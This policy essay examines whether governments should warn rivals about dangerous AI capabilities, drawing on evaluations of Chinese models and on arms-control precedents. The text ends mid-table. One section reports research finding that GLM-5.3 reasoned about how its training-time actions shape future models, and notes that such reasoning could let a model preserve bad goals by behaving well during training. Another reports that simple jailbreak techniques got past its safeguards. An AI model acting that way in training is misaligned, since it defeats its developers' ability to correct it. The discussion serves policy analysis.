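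The example depends on having that year. With Chinese models perhaps 90 days behind, the repairs would have to happen about four times as fast. The example also depends on the adversary not learning of the ability too soon. O'Brien and colleagues want to tell only those who need to know, and the first governments they suggest informing are the Five Eyes. They also mention the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons and does not include China. Their system would therefore suit a government that warns only its allies, although the same coordinator could send a report to a rival if political leaders decided to.

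The interviews help explain why companies hold back. Developers fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. A test that draws nuclear secrets out of a model might break the law. In 2024 the government also had no clear office to receive voluntary reports. Vague definitions, on the other hand, may lead companies worried about liability to report everything, burying the findings that matter.

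### Scheduled reports and sudden gains

When the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports under the 2023 order, IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* objected that they might miss rapid breakthroughs and recommended letting officials demand extra reports between the scheduled ones. SB 53's quarterly summaries have the same weakness, although the law also calls for written updates "as appropriate".

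Scheduled reports are still useful because they show trends, and because a company has to file them even when it thinks it has nothing alarming to say, which makes a missing report easier to notice. The sensible fix is to add a short deadline for a few named abilities. For example, developers could have to report within 72 hours that a model can break into well-defended networks without human help, and leave less urgent findings for the quarterly reports.

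IAPS also suggested that the department write criteria in advance for sharing reports, and tag reports by subject for particular recipients. Its recommendations concerned domestic bodies, but the same method could be used to share reports abroad. A report tagged "industrial control software" might go to the State Department on the day it arrived, which would shorten the stage where the cryptography findings seem to have been delayed longest.

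### Does domestic reporting have to come first?

One view is that a government should not promise to warn others about findings until it requires its own companies to report them. Otherwise officials could escape the promise by truthfully saying they didn't know. A rival that later discovers the model can't tell whether the US government was unaware of the danger or hid it. A government that has to pass on whatever it learns might even avoid asking companies what they have found.

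The promise might also lead companies to tell their own government less. They already worry about leaks, and they would worry more if a voluntary report to CAISI could reach Beijing. This is probably the strongest reason for a legal duty to report at home, because a company that has to report anyway can't respond by staying quiet.

The reply is that domestic rules take too long and don't last. The federal duty of 2023 lasted less than 15 months. New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Neither the United States nor China now has a working duty to report findings, and if models keep improving at the current pace, several generations of models could pass before both countries do.

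When the International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007, countries immediately had to report the outbreaks they knew about, but they had five years to build the surveillance needed to find them. Most missed that deadline, but the United States and Mexico reported early cases of a new swine flu in April 2009, well before the deadline. Countries could start reporting while they were still building surveillance because even partial information about disease was worth sharing.

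The same order could work for AI, at least for hacking and cryptography, where the largest American developers already seem to tell their government a good deal. Washington and Beijing could promise to tell each other about a short list of findings within days of learning of them, then tighten domestic reporting. This would achieve much less for automated AI research, because the models that matter most there are the ones companies keep for their own staff, and neither government is known to require a report on what those models can do.

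## Could foreign evaluators find the capability without being told?

A duty to warn matters less if other states can discover a dangerous ability themselves. Government institutes, companies and non-profits now routinely test foreign models, and have published at least one result within a week of a model's release. How much they learn depends mostly on their access to the model.

Outsiders can test an open-weight model about as thoroughly as its developer can. They can download the parameters, run the model on their own computers as often as they like, strip out its safeguards and train it further on hacking or biology, all without the developer learning what they tried.

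A model available only through the developer's website or programming interface is harder to test. Filters may block the questions that matter most, and the developer can close the account of anyone who keeps asking them. If the model refuses, a tester often can't tell whether it lacks the ability. Access also depends on where the tester lives. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially serve users in mainland China, for example, while Americans can download the leading Chinese models. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without an invitation, such as the one Britain's AI Security Institute received for Mythos Preview.

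Suppose three foreign models can all break into the same brand of industrial controller. The first has open weights, so other states can test it themselves, and a notice saves them some weeks of testing. The second is available only through an online service, and a notice can describe what it does with its filters off, which outsiders can't easily measure. The third is unreleased, so other states would have no finding without a notice.

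Foreign evaluators can't download an open-weight model until its parameters go online, and criminals can download it just as soon. So even for these models, a warning would be most useful before release, when foreign evaluators are least able to find the capability themselves.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models, has evaluated several Chinese models. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

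The test of Kimi K3 shows what evaluators can do with partial access. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American institutes working together, published results from two tests:

- ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asks it to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the best American models did in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.
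- On the British institute's 32-step simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on ExploitBench alone and had wider error bars than their estimates for other models. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. UK AISI planned to put Kimi K3 through the same tests as other open-weight models once its parameters were public.

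More groups have published on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Z.ai itself gave the first warning, and did so publicly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would wait two weeks before releasing the parameters for download, while it strengthened its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions. An expert told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

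American evaluators mostly confirmed the warning. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in Anthropic's tests. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model.

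### How Japan nearly missed it

Japan's AI Safety Institute had the same full access but at first got a very different result. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that when the institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model averaged 0.61 out of a possible 16 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80.

The institute's staff had expected the opposite, since other groups had reported that the new model was better at attacks. They found in the logs that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its code for scoring. After they changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and its predecessor 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack in eight tasks, and its predecessor in none.

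An institute with no reason to expect a strong model might have believed the first score. So a notice can help even when the parameters are public, because foreign evaluators who receive it will know that a low score is probably a mistake. The notice could also include the settings that the developer used.

The Japanese institute had also reported on 2 October that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. That was a fair conclusion from its tests of GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's parameters had been public for about a month by then.

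The corrected result also has limits. The tests ran V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser, and the flaws were already known, so the model may have seen solutions during training. Most governments could afford such tests, since running all 41 tasks on GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and an estimated $679 in usage fees. But many lack staff who would know that 0.61 was wrong.

### A finding that nobody was looking for

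While reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, researchers at the safety laboratory Apollo Research noticed reasoning that a test of hacking ability would not have shown. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. For example, it sometimes considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training.

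In the reported examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving well during training.

Outsiders can't investigate this fully by downloading a model. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators need to study such reasoning over the course of training, and a published model is only the end product. Z.ai would have to search its own training records or let someone else search them.

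### Testing in the other direction

Chinese groups test American models too. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, runs a public risk-monitoring platform that compares Chinese, American and European models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. But the strongest American models are closed, so Chinese evaluators usually have to test them from outside, with their safeguards on.

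This makes a notice from Washington more useful to Beijing than one from Beijing would be to Washington. American evaluators could check Z.ai's warning within weeks, but if an American company finds a dangerous ability in a model it keeps for its own staff, Chinese evaluators can't test that model.

### Would outside tests come in time?

Results from the most recent tests were published one to 11 weeks after the model's first release. By then its parameters were usually public.

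| Model | Evaluator | Days from release to result | Parameters already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI | 7 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 34 | Yes, for about three weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 46 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Apollo Research | 62 | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 77 | Yes |

Only the Kimi K3 result was published before the model's planned download date, giving defenders four days. Governments may have known their results before publishing them. CAISI, for example, finished its report on GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing it.

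### The first Soviet bomb

The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic bomb test without being told. The Soviet Union secretly exploded the bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its air filters. More flights collected more dust, and laboratories used its composition to estimate when the explosion had happened. American officials told Britain, whose aircraft also took samples, and a panel of senior scientists reviewed the evidence. On 23 September President Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R."

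The Soviet news agency TASS replied two days later. It attributed the reports to large-scale blasting for construction, but added that the Soviet Union had possessed the atomic weapon since 1947. Moscow did not admit to the test, but hardly anyone needed an admission to conclude that it had taken place.

Detection worked here because a bomb test scatters evidence that planes can collect, but it gave Washington no warning before the test. On 20 September, three weeks after the explosion, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

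Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other countries can measure its capabilities themselves, much as they can measure a nuclear explosion. An unreleased model is harder to assess, like the Soviet bomb programme before its first test in August 1949. Satellites can photograph the data centre where the model runs, and analysts can estimate the computing power inside, but neither shows whether the model can break into a power grid. American intelligence misjudged the timing of the Soviet bomb by almost four years, and an outsider guessing at an unreleased model's capabilities could also be badly wrong.

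### What does a foreign finder owe, and to whom?

Moscow already knew it had a bomb when Truman announced the Soviet test. A foreign evaluator of an AI model, by contrast, may discover a capability that neither the developer nor its government knows about. There is no agreed rule on whom the evaluator should then tell.

Telling the developer first, as security researchers do with software flaws, suits a model that people can only use online, because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day.

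It doesn't suit a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a developer cannot recall published parameters, and that users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, likewise says that someone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well they resist trick questions. The developer can improve its next version, but the old one stays in circulation.

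Keeping quiet for 90 days while the developer works on a fix would therefore protect almost nobody. The people who can still reduce the harm are those whose systems the model can attack, so a finder should tell them soon after telling the developer. In practice that means telling the makers of the vulnerable software, the finder's own public, and other governments, including the developer's.

Before a planned release, the developer can still hold the model back. If the two institutes had found that Kimi K3 could reliably take over hardened networks, telling Moonshot and the Chinese government at once would have been the only way to prevent the release of its parameters. Their published assessment does not mention contacting either one, and they may have seen no need to, since they judged the model well below the American frontier. Evaluators who found a more dangerous capability would probably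 do best to give the developer and its government a deadline of a few days, then warn everyone else.

Højmark and Newman published their finding so that other researchers could study the behaviour and developers would know to look for it. They also urged any developer that finds such reasoning during training to disclose it publicly. Publishing it carried little risk, since the finding does not help anyone carry out an attack. A government that learned about a model through espionage would find disclosure much harder, because a warning could expose its source.

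### Who would believe a rival's evaluation?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China and put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it compared their performance, cost and adoption with those of American models. It also warned that security shortcomings and censorship could put developers, consumers and US national security at risk. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as advice to choose American models.

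Companies have motives too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Fasano and colleagues contrasted GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with Claude's, which withstood the same techniques. But they acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could also help defenders.

Open parameters make such suspicions easier to test, because anyone can repeat the evaluation. On ExploitBench's 16-point scale, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported about 8.7 for GLM-5.3, Japan's institute got 8.34, and the American agency CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each task. The three therefore agree fairly closely on how good the model is at this kind of hacking, though they might still dispute whether Z.ai should have released it.

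Nobody could make the same check on a closed model. A Chinese institute might discover through an online account that an American model could help design a pathogen. If the company then shut the account and the institute announced its finding, American officials could call it propaganda, and few outsiders could show otherwise.

Foreign findings don't seem to have changed much so far. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot still released Kimi K3's parameters after the joint assessment. Z.ai did delay GLM-5.3, but because of its own tests. There is little public evidence that the Chinese government responded to either American assessment.

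### Joint testing by national institutes

The United States and Britain have produced test results that both governments endorse, most recently on Kimi K3. Their institutes also jointly tested models before release under the Biden administration, according to NIST's list of past work. A wider group of national institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works on common methods. UK AISI reported that the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining good practice in evaluation.

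China was not a founding member of that network. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the institutes, and it mainly represents China in international discussions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association did not appear to be set up to test models. Several of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though the quality of their evaluations is sometimes unclear.

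The United States and China don't appear to have published any joint test result. They could most easily start with an open-weight model. An American and a Chinese institute could each run GLM-5.3 with the same settings, and neither would learn a secret, since both already have the model. The Japanese case suggests that most of the work would be agreeing on the settings.

### What would settle the question

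For every frontier model since 2024, someone could work out when the developer first knew of a dangerous ability, when foreign evaluators first found it, and when criminals could first use it. If evaluators usually found the ability well before criminals could use it, states could rely on outside testing and do without most notices. Z.ai's warning and the tests in the table suggest that evaluators usually find it after criminals can use it, but this evidence covers only three models from two Chinese companies.

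A blind trial would be more informative. Developers could give foreign institutes access to ten models in which they had confirmed a dangerous ability, without saying which ability. Half the institutes would get the parameters and half an ordinary online account. If those with the parameters identified the ability in nine of the ten models within two weeks, a notice about a published open-weight model would add little. If they identified it in only four, which the first Japanese run makes plausible, a notice would be worth sending even about a model that everyone can download.

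Even if a trial showed that foreign institutes could find the capability in released models without being told, they would still depend on notices to learn about unreleased models, which they can't access. A government could let a rival's evaluators test those models, but that would reveal more than a written warning.

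## Have states declared new weapons capabilities to rivals before?

States have announced new capabilities to their rivals fairly often. Since 1936 they have promised to declare new warships, missiles, army equipment, nuclear plants and biological laboratories, sometimes before building them. Unlike the nuclear accident convention, none of these arrangements required an accident first.

In their declarations, governments were mostly truthful about what rivals could see for themselves, but they often lied about the rest or left it out.

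### Warships, four months before the keel

The Second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936, limited the size of warships and their guns. It also required each party to tell the others what it planned to build, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. By the end of April each year, a party had to list the ships in its annual programme. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send 15 particulars of the ship, including its displacement, speed, guns and torpedo tubes. If it changed the design significantly before starting work, it had to declare the change and wait another four months. Within a month of finishing the ship, it had to send the particulars again, as built.

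The recipients had to keep this information confidential until the sender published it. The treaty had no inspection clause, so navies relied on attachés, spies and what people could see of a battleship during its years in a shipyard.

The three signatories were on good terms, so their treaty is a weak test. Britain's July 1937 agreement with Germany is a better test. It also required four months' notice, and Germany broke it. The Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history site PHDN, found that Germany had falsified the displacement of its battleships by 20 percent. A German navy memorandum in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938) gives the figures. The Scharnhorst displaced 31,300 tons, but Germany had told Britain 26,000. The future Bismarck displaced 41,700, but Germany had declared 35,000, the limit in the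 1936 treaty. Naval staff advised against declaring more than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

Germany told Britain that these ships existed but lied about how powerful they were. In May 1941, a British officer who had watched the Bismarck sink told the Daily Express (1941) that she looked nearer 50,000 tons than 35,000. Germany had already ended the agreement in 1939, arguing in its notice (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*) that exchanging information required "open confidence" between the two sides.

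Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty, so it and Britain exchanged no information, according to Papers Past's *Naval Armament Programmes*, a 1937 newspaper report. In February 1938, Britain, the United States and France asked Japan whether it was building battleships over the limit. Japan refused to answer and objected that its silence proved nothing, according to Papers Past's *Naval Building*. Its ambassador in London then asked privately what assurances would be enough, whether Japan would get the same information in return, and whether the information would become public. British officials replied that they had no objection to an exchange and that Parliament need not see the figures. Nothing came of the approach. The American diplomat Johnson had reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the British did not expect much from it.

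In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, US Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of oversized ships, but he considered Japan's refusal to give information a threat to American security in itself. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, Britain announced that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan would not deny them. On 30 June the three powers raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). Japan had in fact started building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

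Japanese naval circles defended the silence by arguing that a country with a weaker navy can't do without secrecy. The American argument about AI is the reverse, that the leader needs secrecy to stay ahead. If both arguments are right, neither side in a race will ever want to declare anything. But silence also hurt Japan, because its rivals assumed the worst and gave themselves permission to build bigger ships.

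### Missiles under New START

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, had a much stronger system of declarations. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, summarises the treaty's limits, which included 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. Each country had to notify the other within five days of the first prototype of a new type of long-range missile arriving at a declared site. The notification form covered the prototype's length, diameter, serial number and coordinates, and a separate form covered abandoned prototypes. Once the missile was ready to count as a new type, the country had to declare its technical data and name a place and date for an exhibition.

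The definition of "new" was narrow, and the two rivals could settle most disputes about it by measuring the missile. For example, a missile counted as a new type if its length or diameter differed by more than 3 percent from every type already declared.

Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Over ten years, the two sides carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications, buzb.uz reported in *New START expires*.

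The best-known exhibition took place in November 2019, when Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a hypersonic glider that rides on a long-range missile and can manoeuvre around missile defences. The Moscow Times' *Russia Shows Off Hypersonic Nuclear Missile to U.S. Inspectors* (2019) noted that the demonstration came before the weapon was deployed. Russia deployed it about a month later.

But President Putin had already announced the glider 20 months earlier, and the Americans probably didn't learn much about how it performs. The treaty counted warheads and let the inspected side cover them as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. A Russian official described Avangard as an optional warhead for a missile that the treaty already covered, according to The War Zone. Other new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, did not fit the treaty's categories. For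 those, either side could use another form to ask about "a new kind of strategic offensive arm," and the other could reply.

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, mainly over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) called the suspension "a compelled measure" and blamed American conduct. Russia kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, presumably because an unannounced launch could look like an attack.

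American officials could still check the main limits to some extent without inspectors, using satellites and other intelligence. FAS reports that they saw no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Sobhan, 2026, *New START*).

### New army equipment in Europe

The Vienna Document covers conventional forces in Europe and is politically rather than legally binding. A state that deploys a new type of major equipment, such as a tank or combat aircraft, must invite the other participants to a demonstration within a year of starting deployment. The 2011 version also allows the demonstration before formal deployment. The OSCE, the European security organisation behind the document, says this lets states save money by combining the demonstration with other events.

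States could wait until a weapon was in service before showing it, even in a system meant to build confidence. The visitors saw equipment that they would soon have seen on exercises anyway. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the yearly data on its forces that the document also requires.

### Nuclear plants, from the decision to build

States without nuclear weapons have to give the IAEA design information about new nuclear facilities. Under a 1976 rule called Code 3.1, they normally had to do so 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a government could finish building a plant in secret without breaking the rule. In response to Iraq's hidden weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, the IAEA's board has asked states since 1992 to report a facility as soon as they decide to build it. Inspectors can then compare the building with the drawings during construction.

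Iran accepted the new rule in 2003, after an opposition group had exposed its enrichment site at Natanz. In 2007 it said it was returning to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement on its own. In 2009 Iran told the agency about a second enrichment plant, which it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders revealed that their intelligence agencies had known about the site for some time.

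Iran argued that it had declared the Fordow plant early, since no nuclear material had arrived. The IAEA held that, under a newer rule, Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Both sides agreed that the plant existed, but their dates for when the duty to report it began were years apart. Iran applied the newer rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in 2021.

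A similar dispute could easily arise over AI. A developer might plan a training run in January, see alarming results halfway through in May, confirm them in July and release the model in October. A promise to warn "in good time" could be read as requiring a warning in any of those months.

### Biological declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange declarations instead. These are now due each April and cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes and a few other subjects.

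Participation has been poor. In most years before 2020, fewer than half of the parties sent a return. More recently, about 100 of nearly 190 have. Some returns contain almost no information, and many governments let only other parties read theirs. For a poor country with no weapons programme, filling in the forms takes work and brings no obvious benefit.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the start, but they left out the biological weapons programme it was running, probably the largest in history. Western governments learned how big it was mainly from a senior scientist who defected in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but a deal that would have let American and British experts visit its laboratories broke down within a few years.

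In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States also had secret biodefence projects it had not declared, including a CIA effort to copy a Soviet germ bomb. Officials considered the work defensive and therefore legal. That summer the government had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, arguing that it would expose commercial and biodefence secrets without catching cheats.

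Biology is the closest of the five cases to AI. An alarming laboratory result is information that someone can easily copy and carry. It may have both peaceful and military uses, and a private company may get it first, without the government knowing. The forms mostly avoid this problem by covering laboratories, staff and budgets, and they don't require a government to declare what a laboratory discovered.

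One form does cover unexpected events, namely outbreaks of disease that seem to deviate from the normal pattern, but according to the guidance, no universal standard defines a deviation. AI would present the same difficulty, as the disagreement over Mythos Preview's lead suggests.

If states adopted voluntary yearly declarations on AI with no means of checking them, the record of biological declarations suggests that perhaps half would take part and that they would leave out whatever mattered most. Other states could also infer very little from a missing declaration. In 1938 the naval powers could draw conclusions from Japan's refusal because they had asked one country one direct question. When 80 or 90 countries fail to send a form every year, nobody can tell which of them are hiding something.

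The biological returns still have some use, because a false or incomplete one gives other governments a specific claim to challenge when evidence comes out. But a defector and a newspaper had to supply that evidence.

### How an AI finding differs

| What states declared | Can outsiders count it? | Who could check | When the duty applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Attachés and spies, with no right to inspect | Four months before construction |
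| Long-range missile | Yes | Inspectors and satellites | When the first prototype arrived at a declared site |
| New army equipment | Yes | Officers at a demonstration | Within a year of deployment starting |
| Nuclear plant | Yes | IAEA inspectors | On the decision to build, under the newer rule |
| Biological laboratory | Partly | Nobody, unless the state agreed to a visit | Once a year |
| AI capability finding | No | Anyone with full access to the model | No agreed duty |

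Missiles and ships are hard to copy, so a declared count of them stays accurate for a while. A developer can copy an AI model to another data centre in minutes, and a hundred copies have the same abilities as one, so an AI declaration would have to describe what the model can do. Germany falsified this kind of information in its declarations of battleships, and Russia could keep it largely hidden when it showed Avangard. A model's score also depends on how testers run it, whereas the Bismarck's weight was a fixed number that the German navy knew.

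Private ownership is less new, since private yards built many of the warships of the 1930s, and the 1936 treaty required governments to report on some of the yards' business. If a country outside the treaty ordered a warship from a British yard, the British government had to promptly tell the other parties when the contract was signed. But a warship under construction was easy to see, and a government may well not know about a test result at an AI company. The biological declarations have the same problem, because a government can complete them properly only if it has surveyed its own laboratories.

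Reciprocity gave states a reason to send information, because they got some back, and it ended the exchange quickly once one side stopped. The difficulty with AI is that the United States would probably have more to declare than China. The naval treaty had no rule to balance such differences. Each party had to give the others a list of its own ships, so a navy with a large programme disclosed more. It is unclear whether Congress would accept such an arrangement with China.

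The biggest difference is timing. None of the agreements required a government to tell its rivals about a discovery when it was made. By the time a navy sent the particulars of a battleship, it had chosen the design and usually the budget, and had known for months or years what the ship was for, so it could plan the disclosure. The treaty required navies to declare how many torpedo tubes a ship had, but not the torpedoes' range. Japan's oxygen-fuelled torpedo, which entered service in the 1930s, far outranged American ones and surprised the US Navy in 1942. Even if Japan had signed the treaty and honoured it, the declarations would not have revealed the torpedo's range. Nor did any agreement require the United States to declare the atomic bomb, the most important military discovery of the period, though American officials argued in 1945 about whether to tell the Soviet Union more.

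### What kind of AI declaration the precedents support

The best counterargument is that an AI company also makes decisions before it discovers anything. It reserves chips, builds or rents a data centre, chooses the size of a training run and sets a start date. These steps are much more like laying a warship's keel than a test result is, and governments could declare them in advance. The scientists who met in Venice suggested something similar when they mentioned declarations of significant training runs. A reporting process already exists, since developers have to notify the European Commission about very large runs.

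A notice of a training run doesn't reveal what the model will be able to do. The naval treaty also partly addressed a similar problem with ships. States were to report a ship's designed speed before construction and its particulars again on completion, so anyone comparing the two reports could see whether the ship was faster than planned.

Suppose the United States and China copied this method. In March, the United States tells China that an American company will start a training run of a stated size in July. The company expects the model to break into about three of 50 agreed practice networks, but tests in November show that it can break into 20. The United States has 30 days to send the new figure, just as a navy had a month to report on a finished ship. Chinese officials would learn that the model was far better at hacking than its maker expected, and that they should check their own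 networks and models. The notice wouldn't explain how the company did it, just as the 1936 particulars didn't include blueprints.

This sort of declaration would fit the precedents in other ways. It could stay confidential, as the naval particulars did. It would apply to every large training run, so sending one would not be a confession. The forms could also include a version of New START's question about new kinds of weapons, so that a government worried by rumours could ask and the other government would have to reply.

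The obvious weakness is that a government could report a test score that was too low, as Germany understated the size of the Bismarck. Satellites might expose an undeclared data centre, but not a false score. Foreign evaluators could check the score once the model was public. That would be late, as it was for the Bismarck, but the next model usually follows within months, and other states would be less likely to believe a government that had lied about the last one.

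Four months' notice would also be far too slow for AI, since a rival might have caught up by then. A system built around training runs would miss gains that come from better tools after training. The naval treaty covered refits that moved a ship into a different category, but navies plan refits, whereas a developer may find out by accident that an old model can do something new. The precedents offer almost no support for a duty to warn a rival within days of such a discovery.

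China has a limited record of such disclosures. It has refused to join nuclear disarmament talks, and in 2024 it suspended strategic stability talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, as FAS notes. But it submits yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2009 it agreed to exchange missile launch notices with Russia. In September 2024 it gave the United States some advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, though American satellites would have detected the launch within minutes.

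## Does warning a rival speed up the AI race?

States have mostly declared things that their rivals could already see or would soon see. But a notice about an unreleased AI model could give a rival new information, and the usual objection to sending one is that the rival would speed up its own AI development.

A competitor can race harder by spending more to finish sooner or by skipping precautions, and doing one doesn't always mean doing the other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

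### What a notice gives away

Suppose the United States tells China that an unreleased American model, after a new kind of training, broke into 20 of the 50 practice networks the two countries agreed to use as a test. The best Chinese model can break into six. Chinese officials would learn that the ability is possible and that their own developers are well behind. They would also learn something about how to catch up from the mention of training. Each of these discoveries could lead them to speed up or slow down their AI development.

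| What the rival learns | Why it might race harder | Why it might slow down or take more care |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is possible | It can commit money to a goal that it now knows is reachable | It has reason to test its own models for the same danger and guard them better |
| How far behind it is | With a small gap, cutting corners could win the race | With a large gap, racing may look pointless, or the leader may turn out to be closer than it feared |
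| How the sender did it | It saves months of research | It could copy the sender's safeguards along with the method |

News that something is possible matters most to a developer that doubted it. A Chinese company that gave a costly project a 30 percent chance of working might not start it, but a credible American notice would raise that estimate to near certainty.

The training method is the easiest part of a warning to leave out, since a power company can usually defend itself without knowing how the attacker's model was trained. A state's position in the race is harder to hide, and most formal work on information in technology races is about the effects of this information.

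### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

- Chance gives each team a capability between zero and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
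- The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability is high, teams differ more in skill, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

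Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what it expects the other to do.

If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions, because cutting safety gains them nothing. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels out the gain.

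If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, and one with 0.4 chooses 0.2. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they expect to lose otherwise.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival 1.4. With full precautions, the leader would score 0.6, and the rival could beat that while keeping a safety level of almost 0.8. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2 and scores 1.4, which the rival can match only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. Against a rival with a capability of 0.4, the same leader could take full precautions and still win.

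The model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4 | Capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
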